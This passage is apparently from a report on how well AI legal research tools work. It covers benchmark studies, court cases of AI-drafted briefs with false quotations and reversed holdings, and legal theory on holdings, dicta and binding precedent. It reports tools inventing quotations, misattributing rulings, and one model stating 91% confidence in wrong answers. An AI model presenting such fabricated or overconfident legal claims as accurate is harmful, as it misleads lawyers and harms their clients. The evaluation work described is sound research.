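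Fourteen questions covered the law of more than one jurisdiction, and scores on these averaged 14 points lower than on the rest. Only ChatGPT did equally well on both kinds. The tools and the lawyers all fell short in some way on the one question that required a survey of all 50 states. Counsel Stack ran out of time, and Alexi summarised a secondary source without looking up the states' own laws. ChatGPT and the lawyers gave correct and complete answers but cited only a handful of public sources. *Benchmarking Legal RAG (2026)* describes specialised tools from Westlaw and LexisNexis for this task, and LexisNexis claims its tool cuts the work from weeks to minutes. The Vals study tested neither.

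Vals AI's legal research study included no product from Thomson Reuters or LexisNexis, which have long dominated American legal research, although Vals AI invited the most widely used research vendors. Some vendors had signed up for legal research in its earlier study but chose not to take part once this became a separate project. Participants could also withdraw before publication, so a company could keep poor results private. Vals AI discloses that at least one participant is its customer. The scores may therefore be higher than a random selection of legal tools would have earned.

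### Why both results can be right

The two studies tested none of the same legal products, and their tests were more than a year apart. Magesh and colleagues chose questions on points where the law varies or had changed, while Vals AI sought typical questions from private practice and told each product which jurisdiction to search. That instruction removed one way a tool can pick the wrong precedent.

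The most important difference between the two studies is probably how they scored answers. Vals AI gave partial credit and reported averages, so a tool could average 78% on 100 questions by answering 78 perfectly and failing 22, or by making a small mistake in every answer. Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained any false statement or rested on a source that did not support it. Under that rule, a tool that made a small mistake in every answer might fail every question.

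*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Vals AI, tested 13 leading models on 413 questions written by legal experts. The models worked as agents that could search the web, search case law and read the pages they found. An answer counted as correct only if it met every required criterion and its cited authorities checked out. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered 42.9% of the questions fully correctly.

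The tool that Drozdov and colleagues tested was not necessarily worse than the 2024 version of Lexis+ AI, which Magesh and colleagues found accurate on 65% of questions. Magesh and colleagues accepted true but partial answers, while Drozdov and colleagues failed any answer that left out a single required point. For the same reason, the 57% of answers that failed did not necessarily all contain something false. Drozdov and colleagues used a language model to grade the answers, but they checked its grades against those of attorneys.

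The average score is a reasonable guide for a lawyer with time to check, because a mostly correct answer with good sources saves work. The strict score matters more when the answer goes into a brief, where one misdescribed case can do harm. Neither the Magesh study nor *Legal Research Bench* reports how often lawyers working without AI would pass the strict test, but the lawyers' 69% in the Vals study suggests they would sometimes fail it.

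### When a specialist tool is the source

The clearest court record of such an error is the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026). A Kentucky man convicted of drug offences was appealing an increase in his sentence for leading others in the crime. His court-appointed lawyer had a staff member upload trial court documents to Westlaw's CoCounsel, which wrote a first draft of the brief. The lawyer then worked on the draft for six hours. The judges became suspicious partly because the file he submitted was named "CoCounsel Skill Results".

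Every authority the judges questioned was real. But three quotations did not appear in the sources cited for them, and the judges could find nothing similar elsewhere. According to the brief, the court had reversed a similar increase in *United States v. Washington*, but the court had upheld that increase. In the other case, *United States v. Anthony*, the court had thrown out an increase for a reason unrelated to Farris's appeal, and the defendant had admitted directing others.

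These citations meet the narrow definition of "hallucination-free" because they identify real documents. But they fail the second and third of the six questions, whether the case contains the quoted words and whether the court held the point it is cited for. The Sixth Circuit refused to pay the lawyer for the appeal and referred him for possible discipline. It also ordered new briefs from a new lawyer, which delayed the client's appeal. The court cited the Magesh study when it warned that lawyers must understand how AI tools go wrong "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers".

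For the Farris brief, CoCounsel had to draft an argument for one side, a task that neither the Magesh study nor the Vals study measured. Both studies used neutral questions, and Vals AI acknowledges that it did not test searching for sources to support a particular argument. A tool may be more likely to misstate a case when asked to use it in a client's favor, much as ChatGPT invented support for Mata's lawyers when they asked for it.

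Other cases are less well documented. Demir mentions *Mercante v. Tarzia*, in which a federal court in New York in October 2026 reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026), the Fifth Circuit ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 after finding that she had used AI to draft much or all of a brief and had not checked it. She named Casetext and vLex, both legal research products, among her sources, but according to Vaquill the court did not establish which tool produced the errors.

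Legal products appear in a substantial share of the cases where someone names the tool. Of the 34 such cases in Pfefferkorn's October 2025 sample, six involved Westlaw tools, three Lexis tools and one CoCounsel. A year later, Vaquill counted 30 to 40 legal products among 117 such entries, or about a quarter to a third.

These counts depend on what lawyers tell the court, and lawyers have reason to name a respected product instead of a free chatbot. They may also be unsure which tool they used. In a 2025 decision published by the New York courts, a lawyer who had cited nonexistent authorities blamed "West Law supported by Google Co-Pilot", though Copilot is a Microsoft product.

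## Can a model tell what a court held from what it merely said?

A reader could have caught the *Farris* brief's error about *United States v. Washington* by turning to the last page of that judgment. Most questions about what a court held are harder to answer. A judgment may be fifty pages long, and most of its sentences set out facts, summarise the parties' arguments, describe other cases or speculate about disputes that have not arisen. Only a few state what the court decided, and lawyers have argued for more than a century about how to identify them.

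That argument also affects the testing of language models, because a test of whether a model found the holding needs an agreed holding.

### Three ways to find a holding

In the 1890s the legal scholar Eugene Wambaugh gave law students a test that courts still use. The student writes out the supposed rule, inserts a word that reverses its meaning, and asks whether the court could still have reached the same decision (instructions reprinted in Abramowicz and Stearns, *Defining Dicta*, 2005). If so, the rule was unnecessary to the decision and is only a dictum.

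The test gives the expected answers for *Dunn v. Harbor Baths*, the invented locker case. The bath would still win if the judges' remark about rented lockers were reversed, so that remark is a dictum. It would lose if the rule about free lockers and a warning were reversed, so that rule is the holding.

Wambaugh's test fails when a court gives two independent reasons. Suppose the *Dunn* judges had also ruled that the bather sued too late. Either reason would have won the case for the bath, so reversing one would not change the outcome. The test would therefore treat both reasons as dicta and leave the case with no holding. The US Supreme Court rejects this result and holds that no ground on which a decision rests is dictum.

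Criminal appeals raise a similar difficulty. A court may rule that the trial judge should have excluded a coerced confession, but uphold the conviction because the mistake made no difference to the verdict. The conviction would have stood either way, yet Abramowicz and Stearns count the ruling on the confession as a holding.

Arthur Goodhart proposed in 1930 that lawyers find a case's holding by identifying the facts the judge treated as material. The holding is then that the same result follows whenever those facts are present. Goodhart presumed that facts of person, time, place, kind and amount are immaterial and that other facts are material, unless the judge indicates otherwise. Under this presumption, the free lockers and the sign in *Dunn* are material, but the bather's name, the year and the value of the purse are not.

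Goodhart's critics answered that a reader can describe the same fact broadly or narrowly, as with the bottle of ginger beer, and get a different rule each time. Lücke, a law professor who defends Goodhart's theory, accepts that "material" and "facts" are ambiguous. He would have later judges compare the actual facts of the old case with those of the new one, instead of turning the old facts into general categories.

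A third approach takes the rule from the judge's own words. *The Adjudicative Model of Precedent* (Tyler, 2020) describes a strong version. Most American courts count a statement as a holding only if it was necessary to the result, but several state courts and one federal appeals court accept any ruling that expressly resolves an issue in the case. A model could apply this test more easily than the other approaches, because the judge has already stated the ruling.

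*Ratio Decidendi and Rules of Law* examines four problems with treating the rule a judge states as the holding. The judge may state no rule, or one that is too wide, or one that is too narrow, and the judges on an appeal court may state unrelated rules.

### One case, three holdings

In *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973), Green said the company refused to hire him because of his race. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that handles such complaints, had not found reasonable cause to support him. The trial judge dismissed the claim, reasoning that nobody could sue without such a finding. The Supreme Court ruled that Title VII, the federal law against job discrimination, does not require one, and sent the claim back for trial.

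The Court also set out how judges should assess these claims. The worker first proves a few basic facts, for instance that he was qualified and the employer turned him down. The employer must then give a legitimate reason, and the worker can try to prove that the reason is a pretext.

| Approach | What the case holds | Does the three-stage method bind? |
|---|---|---|
| Wambaugh's test | A worker can sue under Title VII without a finding of reasonable cause | No |
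| Goodhart's material facts | A person who says an employer refused to hire him because of his race, and who has no such finding, can go to trial | No |
| The judge's stated rule | A worker can sue without the finding, and courts must assess the claim in three stages | Yes |

Under Wambaugh's test, the three-stage method is not part of the holding, because Green's claim would have gone back for trial whatever method the Court had described. The ruling on the agency's finding is part of it, since the opposite ruling would have kept the claim out of court. But the student has to state the proposition before reversing it, and a narrower version, limited to race or to hiring, would also pass.

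Goodhart's approach gives the narrowest holding in the table, because the refusal to hire and the applicant's race both look material. A reader who wanted a broader rule could drop race by arguing that it is merely the "kind" of discrimination. The holding would then also cover a woman who says an employer rejected her because of her sex.

The three-stage method is the most famous part of the case. Leval (2006), a federal appeals judge, uses it in *Judging Under the Constitution* as a leading example of dictum in disguise. He argues that the case should have ended once the Court had ruled on the agency's finding. McAllister quotes the opposing view, that later courts cannot dismiss frameworks like this one as mere dicta just because they go beyond the minimum needed to settle a dispute.

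The judgment gives some support to the opposing view, that the order of proof was more than dictum. The Court called it the critical issue before it. The appeals court had already ruled that Green did not need the agency's finding, and the Supreme Court agreed, so its main addition was its account of how the trial should run. Judges have used that method in discrimination cases ever since. A model that told a lawyer to ignore the method as dictum would be giving bad advice, even though a respected judge's analysis supports that reading.

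Abramowicz and Stearns offer a definition meant to avoid the weaknesses of the older ones. Under it, a holding consists of the propositions on the court's chosen path of reasoning that the court actually decided, that rest on the facts of the case, and that lead to the judgment. A court can have two holdings if it takes two paths to the same result, and it can choose a broad rule where a narrow one would have been enough. The remark about rented lockers in *Dunn* is still a dictum, because the case did not involve rented lockers.

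Under their definition, a court also does not decide an issue by staying silent on it. If a court resolves a dispute without asking whether the plaintiff had the right to sue, it has not held that he did, even though its decision makes no sense unless he did. But the definition would not end the dispute over *McDonnell Douglas*, because Leval's objection is that the three-stage method did not lead to the judgment. Llewellyn had concluded in *Remarks on the Theory of Appellate Decision and the Rules or Canons* that there is no single right way to read a case.

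### When courts follow dicta

Leval's own test resembles Wambaugh's, except that a statement is dictum only if reversing it would change neither the court's result nor its reasoning. He illustrates it with a lawsuit over a card game whose rules nobody yet fully understands. One player has three jacks and the other has a pair of queens. The court rules for the player with the jacks, writing that queens beat jacks in equal numbers but three of a kind always beats a pair. The statement about queens is dictum, because the court could have written the reverse without changing anything else.

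He complains that judges increasingly treat such statements as law. In *Barapind v. Enomoto* (2005), India wanted the United States to extradite a Sikh militant on murder charges. In an earlier case, an Irishman named Quinn had lost because there was no uprising for his crime to be part of. The court had also discussed when a crime counts as "incidental" to an uprising, though this could not have affected the outcome. The trial judge in *Barapind* declined to follow that discussion, but the Ninth Circuit told the judge it was the law of the circuit whether or not the earlier court had needed it.

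The Ninth Circuit's position fits Tyler's description of the one federal appeals court that defines a holding more broadly. The same paragraph could therefore be a holding in the Ninth Circuit and dictum in the First. A model asked whether a statement is part of the holding needs to know which court's definition applies.

Leval gives practical reasons for caution about dicta. The parties usually have no interest in arguing a point that won't affect their case, so the court may hear no argument against it. The court also has no concrete facts to test the rule against. Nobody can appeal a dictum, and the other judges on the panel tend to read it less carefully than the reasoning that decides the case. When Leval looks up an improbable claim in a brief, he often finds that the cited court did write it, but as an aside.

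Dicta are still useful because they can mark the limits of a holding, as Michael Boudin, then chief judge of the First Circuit, pointed out to Leval. A court may hold that three facts together justify a claim, and add that a fourth would defeat it. The remark about rented lockers in *Dunn* marks such a limit. A model that omits the remark may describe the holding too broadly, and one that reports it as part of the holding will overstate what the court settled.

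Lower courts seldom rely openly on the distinction between holding and dictum. *Dicta, Schmicta* (Klein and Devins, 2013) found that federal appeals courts and state courts each meaningfully invoke it in about 1 in 4,000 cases, and federal trial courts in about 1 in 2,000. Lower courts hardly ever refuse to follow a higher court's statement because it is dictum. So a model that treats every statement by a higher court as law will often predict correctly what a lower court will do. Its training text will also contain few examples of a judge explaining why a statement does not bind.

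### Which judge's words count

Several judges usually decide an appeal together, and they may publish several opinions under one citation. A dissenting judge explains why the court should have reached a different result. A concurring judge agrees with the result and may give other reasons.

If a majority agrees on the reasoning, that reasoning is the holding, even if a concurring judge would reach the same result on narrower grounds. In *Hopwood v. Texas* (1996), two of three Fifth Circuit judges ruled that the University of Texas law school could not consider race to promote diversity. The third would have struck down the school's programme on narrower grounds. The broad ruling was the holding, though later Supreme Court decisions have overtaken it.

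Judges who disagree with a decision are also unreliable sources on what it held. When the full Fifth Circuit refused to rehear *Hopwood*, the dissenting chief judge referred to the panel's "injunction" against considering race, but Abramowicz and Stearns note that the panel had denied an injunction. A model given only the dissent could wrongly report that the panel had granted one.

The US Supreme Court sometimes decides a case without a majority agreeing on the reasons. Suppose six of the nine justices rule that the police searched a phone unlawfully. Four say that the police always need a warrant to search a phone, and the other two say only that the police need one when the owner is already in custody. Under *Marks v. United States* (1977), lower courts take the holding from the justices who supported the result on the narrowest grounds, which here means the opinion of the two. The broad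 rule in the four-vote opinion does not bind lower courts, even though that opinion comes first in the document and looks like the Court's ruling.

### How models misread a judgment

A reader can mistake many parts of a judgment for its holding. Judges usually describe the losing argument before they reject it, and an appeals court that reverses a ruling has to explain the ruling first. These descriptions often state a legal rule in plain, confident language, and the words that show whose view it is, such as "the defendant contends", may appear only once. If a search tool cuts the judgment into passages, the rejection may end up in a different passage from the argument.

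Magesh and colleagues concluded that the three legal research tools they tested could not consistently identify a case's holding. Four errors by Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research show how the mistakes arise.

- **Robers v. United States (2014).** The tool said that when a lender receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan, this counts as returning part of the loan money. The Supreme Court held the opposite. The tool's version was close to what Robers had argued and lost.
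- **Bragg v. Linden Research (2007).** The tool said the court had recognised that players of the online game *Second Life* fully own the intellectual property in what they create there. The court was only describing an announcement by the defendant, the company that runs the game.
- **Chizmar v. Mackie (1995).** The tool reported that the Alaska Supreme Court had ruled out damages for emotional harm from a misdiagnosis unless the patient also suffered a physical injury. That was the trial court's view. The Supreme Court reversed it and let the question go to a jury.
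- **Doo v. Packwood (1968).** The tool said the court had found a ban on running a grocery store in a building potentially unenforceable. The trial court had done so, and the appeals court reversed it.

All four citations lead to real cases on the right subject. In *Chizmar* and *Doo*, the tool's statement would have been a fair account of the trial court's decision if it had named that court. A reader who searched the judgment for the key words would probably find a passage that seemed to confirm the tool's statement.

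Models can also take a rule from the background of a case. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law that made it a crime to camp on state land without permission, citing *Byrd v. State* (2023), but did not mention that the Missouri Supreme Court struck the law down in that case.

Overstatement can combine with these errors. Westlaw's tool said that *United States v. Winter Rose Old Rock* had recognised a whole section of the federal criminal code, on supervision after prison, as unconstitutional. The defendant had argued this, and the Tenth Circuit rejected it. The court had discussed *United States v. Haymond* (2019), in which the Supreme Court split 4–1–4 and found one application of one subsection unconstitutional. The tool's answer broadened that narrow ruling and attributed it to the Tenth Circuit.

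None of the twenty errors that Magesh and colleagues tabulate is clearly a case of a tool reporting a dictum or a dissent as law, though the tools may still make such errors. A grader can quote one sentence to show that a tool has reversed the result of *Robers*, but must choose among the definitions of Wambaugh, Leval and others to call a statement dictum. Where courts follow dicta anyway, a grader might reasonably see no error.

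### The *Jones* quotation

Above the Law's *Court's Latest Order In Elon Musk Case Includes Pretty Glaring Hallucination* describes a similar mistake in a judge's November 2025 order. Aaron Greenspan, who developed the legal website PlainSite, was suing Elon Musk and others in California. The defendants invoked a state law that protects speech from abusive lawsuits and asked the court to strike claims. Greenspan objected that they had missed the deadline.

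The judge granted their request, finding that the statute gave the court discretion to hear a late motion. A handwritten insert added that an amended motion counts as filed on the original's date if the original substantially complied with the rules, citing *Jones v. Goodman*, a California appeals decision.

That was the defendants' argument in *Jones*. The appeals court rejected it in the next paragraph as "not well taken", because a motion is not a pleading and the defendants had cited no authority for extending the rule. Greenspan pointed out in a later brief that the paragraph the judge relied on begins "Defendants contend". The order also puts quotation marks around wording that does not appear in *Jones*. It therefore fails the second and third of the six questions, although its citation leads to a real and relevant case.

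Nobody has shown that the judge or a clerk used AI, and Above the Law acknowledges that a person may have misread the case. The judge had already relied on the court's discretion, so the order did not depend wholly on *Jones*. A trial court's order does not bind other courts, but a later brief could quote this one as a judge's reading of *Jones*, and a model searching for support could retrieve it without the decision that contradicts it.

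### Choosing a holding from five

The best-known test is CaseHOLD, a dataset that Zheng, Guha and three other researchers released in 2021. When American judges cite a case, they often add a short description in brackets that begins with the word "holding". For each question, the researchers removed one such description from a passage and offered five to choose from, including the one the judge wrote and four with similar wording taken from citations to other cases.

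The passage in one question states that the Coast Guard may board American vessels for safety inspections without suspecting a crime, and may search them more thoroughly with reasonable suspicion. It then cites *United States v. Wright-Barker*. The right answer is that a requirement of reasonable suspicion for searches on the high seas satisfies the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches. The wrong answers include one about strip searches of prisoners and one about forfeiting property.

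Arvin (2025), in *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs*, gave all 5,314 questions in the test set to eight models from OpenAI, Amazon and Meta. Each company's larger models did better than its smaller ones. The best model, GPT-4o, scored 0.744 on a measure that is close to the share of right answers here. Guessing would score about 0.2. GPT-4o matched many models specially trained for legal text, though not the best of them.

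All eight models gave the same answer to 2,165 of the questions, and 92% of those answers were right. Average accuracy fell to 58% when the models split between two answers and 40% when they gave three, so disagreement between models is a useful warning that an answer may be wrong.

The passages come from published judgments, so a model might have seen the answers in training. Arvin had another model replace every case name and citation with an invented one, leaving the legal discussion alone. GPT-4o's score fell only to 0.728, and 88% of its answers stayed the same, so it is unlikely that the model was simply recalling answers from the case names. It may still have recognized the surrounding text, since the typical rewrite left about 90% of it unchanged, and Arvin does not treat the result as conclusive.

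Demir repeated the check in October 2026 with ten newer or comparable models and added a test that showed each model only the citation. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash still chose the right holding 74% of the time. It may have inferred some of those answers from the case name, since "In re" often signals a bankruptcy or a family matter. Invented names and citations lowered the models' accuracy by 0.5 to 5.7 percentage points, much as in Arvin's study. So the models knew many of the cases but could usually choose the right holding without that knowledge.

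### When the right holding is missing

A lawyer searching for authority does not know in advance whether any exists. Demir therefore changed CaseHOLD, replacing the right holding in 1,670 of the 5,314 questions with a similarly worded one from another case. Every question also had a sixth option for when none of the listed holdings was the one the judge had cited the case for.

In one altered question, a court declines to introduce a remedy that seems better only in hindsight, and cites *In re Bernal*. The replacement holding compares claims brought too late with remedies sought too late. Like the passage, it mentions remedies, but it comes from another case. All six text-generating models chose it.

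| Model | Picked a holding when none was right | Picked "none" when a right one was there | Right answers on the original test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.8% | 4.2% | 88.2% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 61.6% | 7.0% | 74.6% |
| Mistral Small | 65.1% | 7.7% | 70.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 67.1% | 2.8% | 77.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81.1% | 2.6% | 75.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.6% | 2.1% | 67.4% |
| Jev (decision model) | 30.1% | 26.2% | 78.3% |
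| pplx-decider (decision model) | 56.5% | 1.8% | 88.1% |

A model's score on the original test is a poor guide to its caution. Claude Haiku 5.5 got more questions right than GLM 5.3 Flash when the right holding was always among the choices, but picked a wrong holding far more often when the right one was missing. In a pilot with 1,000 questions, Demir also asked GPT-6 Luna how confident it was. When no choice was right and it picked one anyway, its stated confidence averaged 91 out of 100.

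The last two rows of the table are decision models, a type that became popular in autumn 2026. They return a probability for each option instead of writing an answer. Jev made the fewest wrong picks, but it also rejected about a quarter of the right holdings. A user can choose how cautious to be with these probabilities, for instance by accepting a holding only if the model gives "none" a low probability.

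Combining models gave the best results. Gemini alone picked a wrong holding on 18.4% of all questions, altered and unaltered. When Demir accepted Gemini's answer only if pplx-decider gave the same one, that rate fell to 9.4%, but the share of questions sent to a person even though the right holding was present rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. A lawyer would have to look up more answers than that, because the 12.7% leaves out questions where no holding was right and the system declined to pick one, which Demir counts as a success. On these numbers, the pair would leave at least a third of all questions without an accepted holding, compared with between a fifth and a quarter for Gemini alone.

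Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong citation is than an unnecessary lookup. Demir tried several ratios. At ten to one, the best policy for most pairs of models sends more than half of the questions to a person, and wrong citations fall to about 2% or less. Nobody has measured the true ratio, but a lawyer who risks a sanction would probably put it higher than ten.

The error rates depend on how often the test leaves out the right holding, which it did in 31% of questions. If the right holding were missing more often, as it might be on an obscure point of law, Gemini's overall error rate would rise from 18.4% towards 37.8%. Demir used mostly small, cheap models with very little reasoning, so larger ones may do better. More reasoning will not necessarily make them more cautious. In a study of twenty datasets that Demir cites, training models to reason sometimes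 made them worse at declining to answer.

### What CaseHOLD does not test

In CaseHOLD, a model has to identify a case's holding from a passage in a later judgment, without the original judgment. It chooses the description that fits the passage. This requires some legal understanding, but it is closer to completing a paragraph than to reading a case. A model could score well and still report the defendant's argument in *Jones* as the ruling.

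The wrong answers in CaseHOLD have the same limitation, because they all come from other cases and so usually concern a different legal point. The mistakes in *Chizmar* and *Doo* involved the right case and the right legal point but gave the wrong court's view of it. CaseHOLD includes a wrong answer like that only by accident.

CaseHOLD's correct answers also depend on how later judges describe earlier cases. Leval warns that when a court writes that an earlier court "held" something, it often means only that the earlier court wrote it. A Ninth Circuit judge could cite Quinn's case as "holding" what it said about crimes incidental to an uprising, and CaseHOLD would mark that description as correct. Because the dataset doesn't separate holdings from dicta, it can't show whether a model does.

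Demir reviews the main legal datasets with checkable answers, which cover contracts, statutes and case law, and describes none that labels statements in a judgment as holding or dicta. Anyone who built one would first have to choose a definition of "holding". For *McDonnell Douglas*, that choice would decide whether the three-stage method was labelled holding or dicta.

Much of this task would not require choosing a definition of "holding". Leval accepts that the line between holding and dictum is not always clear, but says that in many cases a statement clearly played no part in the result. A test could give a model the full judgment and five statements from it: the ruling, the losing side's argument, the trial court's reversed view, a sentence from the dissent and an obvious aside. Lawyers would agree on nearly all of those labels, whichever definition they preferred. The doubtful statements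 could go in a separate set, where a good answer would be that courts might disagree.

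## Can a model tell binding authority from persuasive or overruled authority?

A lawyer can describe a holding correctly and still lose the point because the decision doesn't bind the judge or because a later court has overruled it. The text of a judgment is rarely enough to determine either, so a model has to get that information elsewhere.

### Why a better argument does not bind

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer separates authority from persuasion by asking why a judge follows a decision. A judge persuaded by the reasoning would follow it even if a student had written it, while a judge who treats the decision as authority follows it because of the court it came from. The difference matters most when the judge thinks the reasoning is wrong, because then only the decision's authority gives her a reason to follow it. Schauer finds the term "persuasive authority" confusing, since judges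 often cite such decisions for their source and not their reasoning, and he prefers to call them optional.

A model that correctly predicts the law's direction may still give bad legal advice. In *Agostini v. Felton* (1997), the US Supreme Court told lower courts to keep following a precedent that directly controls their case, even if the Court's later decisions seem to have undermined the precedent's reasoning, because only the Supreme Court may overrule its own decisions. A trial judge who ignores such a precedent has made a legal error, even if the Court overrules it a month later.

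### When a court must follow itself

A higher court binds the courts below it. Whether a court must follow its own earlier decisions depends on the court.

| Court | Must it follow its own earlier decisions? |
|---|---|
| US federal trial judge | No, and colleagues' decisions in the same district do not bind either |
| US appeals court, panel of three | Yes, if published, until the full court or the Supreme Court changes the law |
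| US appeals court, full court ("en banc") | No, and it can overrule panels |
| US Supreme Court | Not strictly, but it looks for more than disagreement |
| English High Court judge | Not strictly, but judges normally follow one another |
| English Court of Appeal | Yes, with three main exceptions |
| UK Supreme Court | Not strictly, but it seldom departs from them |

*Young v Bristol Aeroplane Co.* (1944) sets out three exceptions to the rule that the Court of Appeal is bound by its own decisions. The court may choose between two of its decisions that conflict. It must not follow one that is inconsistent with a ruling of the highest court. It need not follow one made *per incuriam*, meaning in ignorance of a statute or precedent that should have controlled the result.

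Federal appeals courts label most of their decisions "unpublished", although anyone can find them online. Federal rules let lawyers cite those issued since 2007 but let each court decide how much weight they carry. In the Sixth Circuit, unpublished decisions do not bind later panels. The Fifth Circuit treats its own unpublished decisions from before 1996 as precedent, so the label's effect depends on the court and the year.

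Since *Erie Railroad v. Tompkins* (1938), a federal court deciding a state-law claim has also had to follow the state's highest court. If that court has not ruled on the question, the federal judge predicts what it would do. Decisions of the state's lower appeals courts are strong evidence, and the judge should follow them unless other evidence shows that the highest court would disagree. A federal appeals court's prediction binds the trial judges below it until the state's courts show that it was wrong. A state court's reading of federal law does not bind a federal judge.

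Reversing a judgment changes the result for the parties, while overruling a precedent removes its rule for later cases but does not give the loser of the old case a new trial. A decision can also stop binding before any court contradicts it. The full Sixth Circuit, for example, cancels a panel's ruling just by agreeing to rehear the case.

### Turning the rules into a filter

Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2024), in *When Precedents Clash*, put much of this into formal logic. They want to check whether a program that predicts the outcomes of cases respects precedent. Their model records which court decided each case, when, and for which side. It also contains two relations between courts, H for "is higher than" and B for "binds". For common-law systems they require

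H ⊆ B ⊆ H ∪ I

where I pairs each court with itself. Every higher court binds the courts below it, and the only binding relation allowed beyond that is a court binding itself.

In their example, an English High Court judge must decide a new case with three relevant precedents. The first is a Supreme Court decision for the plaintiff, which no longer counts because the Supreme Court later overruled it. The Court of Appeal then ruled for the plaintiff despite the overruling, and later ruled for the defendant. The first Court of Appeal decision was a mistake, but a High Court judge has no power to disregard a higher court's mistake, so both decisions still count. The model's tie-breaking rule is to follow the most recent decision of the highest court, so the defendant wins.

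To run this filter, a program has to follow each chain of decisions to its end rather than check one case at a time. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2025) describes a precedent that a later decision seems to have overruled. If the later decision itself conflicted with a binding precedent, it had no power to overrule, and the older precedent regains its force. Conversely, a decision that seems to conflict with a binding precedent is sound if another court had already overruled that precedent. The 2024 model treats the UK Supreme Court as bound by its own decisions, with a marker for cases in which it may depart from them, while the 2025 model treats it as not bound by them.

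For an American lawyer, the filter needs an extra step at the start, because one lawsuit can raise questions of federal and state law.

1. Separate the legal questions, and identify whose law governs each.
2. Keep the decisions of courts that bind this judge on that question.
3. Remove unpublished decisions if the court that issued them does not treat them as binding.
4. Remove any decision that a court with the power to do so had reversed, vacated or overruled on this point by today's date, or that a statute had replaced.
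5. If the remaining decisions conflict, follow the highest court. Between decisions of the same court, apply that court's own rule for conflicts.

Suppose a member sues a gym in Columbus, Ohio, in federal court over a watch stolen from a free locker. One claim relies on a federal statute, invented for this example, that lets customers sue a business for hiding earlier thefts, and the parties dispute whether the statute covers free lockers. The other claim is for negligence under Ohio law, and the gym says its warning sign protects it. The judge can hear both claims because they arise from the same events. A search returns seven decisions, also invented for this example, and a model describes each holding correctly.

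| Decision | Holding | Status for this judge |
|---|---|---|
| Ninth Circuit, 2021 | The federal statute covers free lockers | Persuasive |
| Sixth Circuit panel, 2012 | The federal statute covers free lockers | Overruled in 2019 |
| Sixth Circuit, full court, 2019 | The federal statute does not cover free lockers | Binding |
| Sixth Circuit panel, 2023, unpublished | The statute covers free lockers that come with a paid membership | Persuasive |
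| Federal trial judge in Cleveland, 2024 | Same as the 2023 panel | Persuasive |
| Sixth Circuit panel, 2005 | Ohio would protect a gym that posts a sign | Displaced in 2009 |
| Ohio Supreme Court, 2009 | In Ohio, a sign does not protect a gym | Binding |

Step 1 assigns the first five decisions to the federal claim and the last two to the Ohio claim. Step 2 removes the decisions by the Ninth Circuit and the Cleveland judge. Step 3 removes the 2023 panel decision, and step 4 removes the 2012 and 2005 panel decisions. One decision remains on each question, so the gym wins the dispute over the statute and the member wins the dispute over the sign.

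Counting decisions or following the most recent ones gives the wrong answer on the federal question, because four of the five decisions favour the member, and so do the three most recent. The filter can also fail if the search misses a case. Without the 2009 Ohio decision, the 2005 prediction would pass every step and the gym would wrongly win on both points.

Bacellar states formally that the search results must include every decision that currently controls the question and, for any decision that a later one has displaced, a decision that displaced it. In a test on software security notices, GPT-4o-mini wrongly reported on 39% of questions that a flaw had no fix when it worked from an ordinary embedding search. The rate fell to 16% when the search also looked up later notices.

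The formal models do not fully fit American courts. The Ohio Supreme Court binds the federal judge in Columbus on Ohio law without being above that judge, which the condition on H and B rules out. Di Florio and colleagues acknowledge that a court's power to bind may depend on the situation, though their example is the English High Court.

Their tie-break is also wrong for much of the United States. If two published Sixth Circuit panel decisions conflict, the earlier one controls, because the later panel had no power to depart from it. Most other circuits have the same rule. The 2024 model gives the right answer for a third panel, which could disregard the later decision as a mistake, but the wrong answer for a trial judge, because it treats the higher court's most recent ruling as binding on lower courts.

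### Can models recognise an overruling?

Step 4 requires someone to know that a court overruled the precedent. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, tested whether models can identify this from the overruling judgment itself. They used 236 pairs from the US Supreme Court, each matching an overruling case with the case or cases it overruled. In every pair, a majority of the Court had said explicitly that it was overruling the older decision. The models received the full text, including any dissents, and the median length of that text was about 17,600 words.

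The first task was to name every case that the judgment overruled. The second was to say whether the newer case had overruled the older one, answering "true", "false" or "unknown". The third was the reverse question of whether the older case had overruled the newer one, which is impossible.

| Model | Named every overruled case | Confirmed the overruling | Rejected the impossible version |
|---|---|---|---|
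| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3% | 42.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 71.2% | 75.4% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.5% | 6.4% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.1% | 1.3% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.8% | 11.9% | 92.0% |

Some wrong answers to the first task were incomplete. *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991) overruled two decisions, and one model named only the more recent. Other wrong answers named a case that the judgment discussed but did not overrule. For *Garland v. Washington* (1914), Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite named *Miles v. Graham*, which the Court decided eleven years later.

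Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better when it had to find the overruled case than when it had to confirm that a case had been overruled. It answered "unknown" to 131 of the 236 confirmation questions. It must have failed to confirm at least 73 overrulings that it had identified correctly in the first task, so poor reading cannot explain all of its failures. GPT-5 answered "unknown" only 3 times but wrongly answered "false" 55 times. A wrong "false" is more dangerous for a lawyer because it presents an overruled case as good law.

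Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models rely on simple logic about dates instead of legal understanding. The third task is weak evidence for this, because a model that always answered "false" would score 100% on it. That model would also score zero on the second task, where Qwen3 scored close to zero, although Qwen3 may have answered "unknown" instead of "false".

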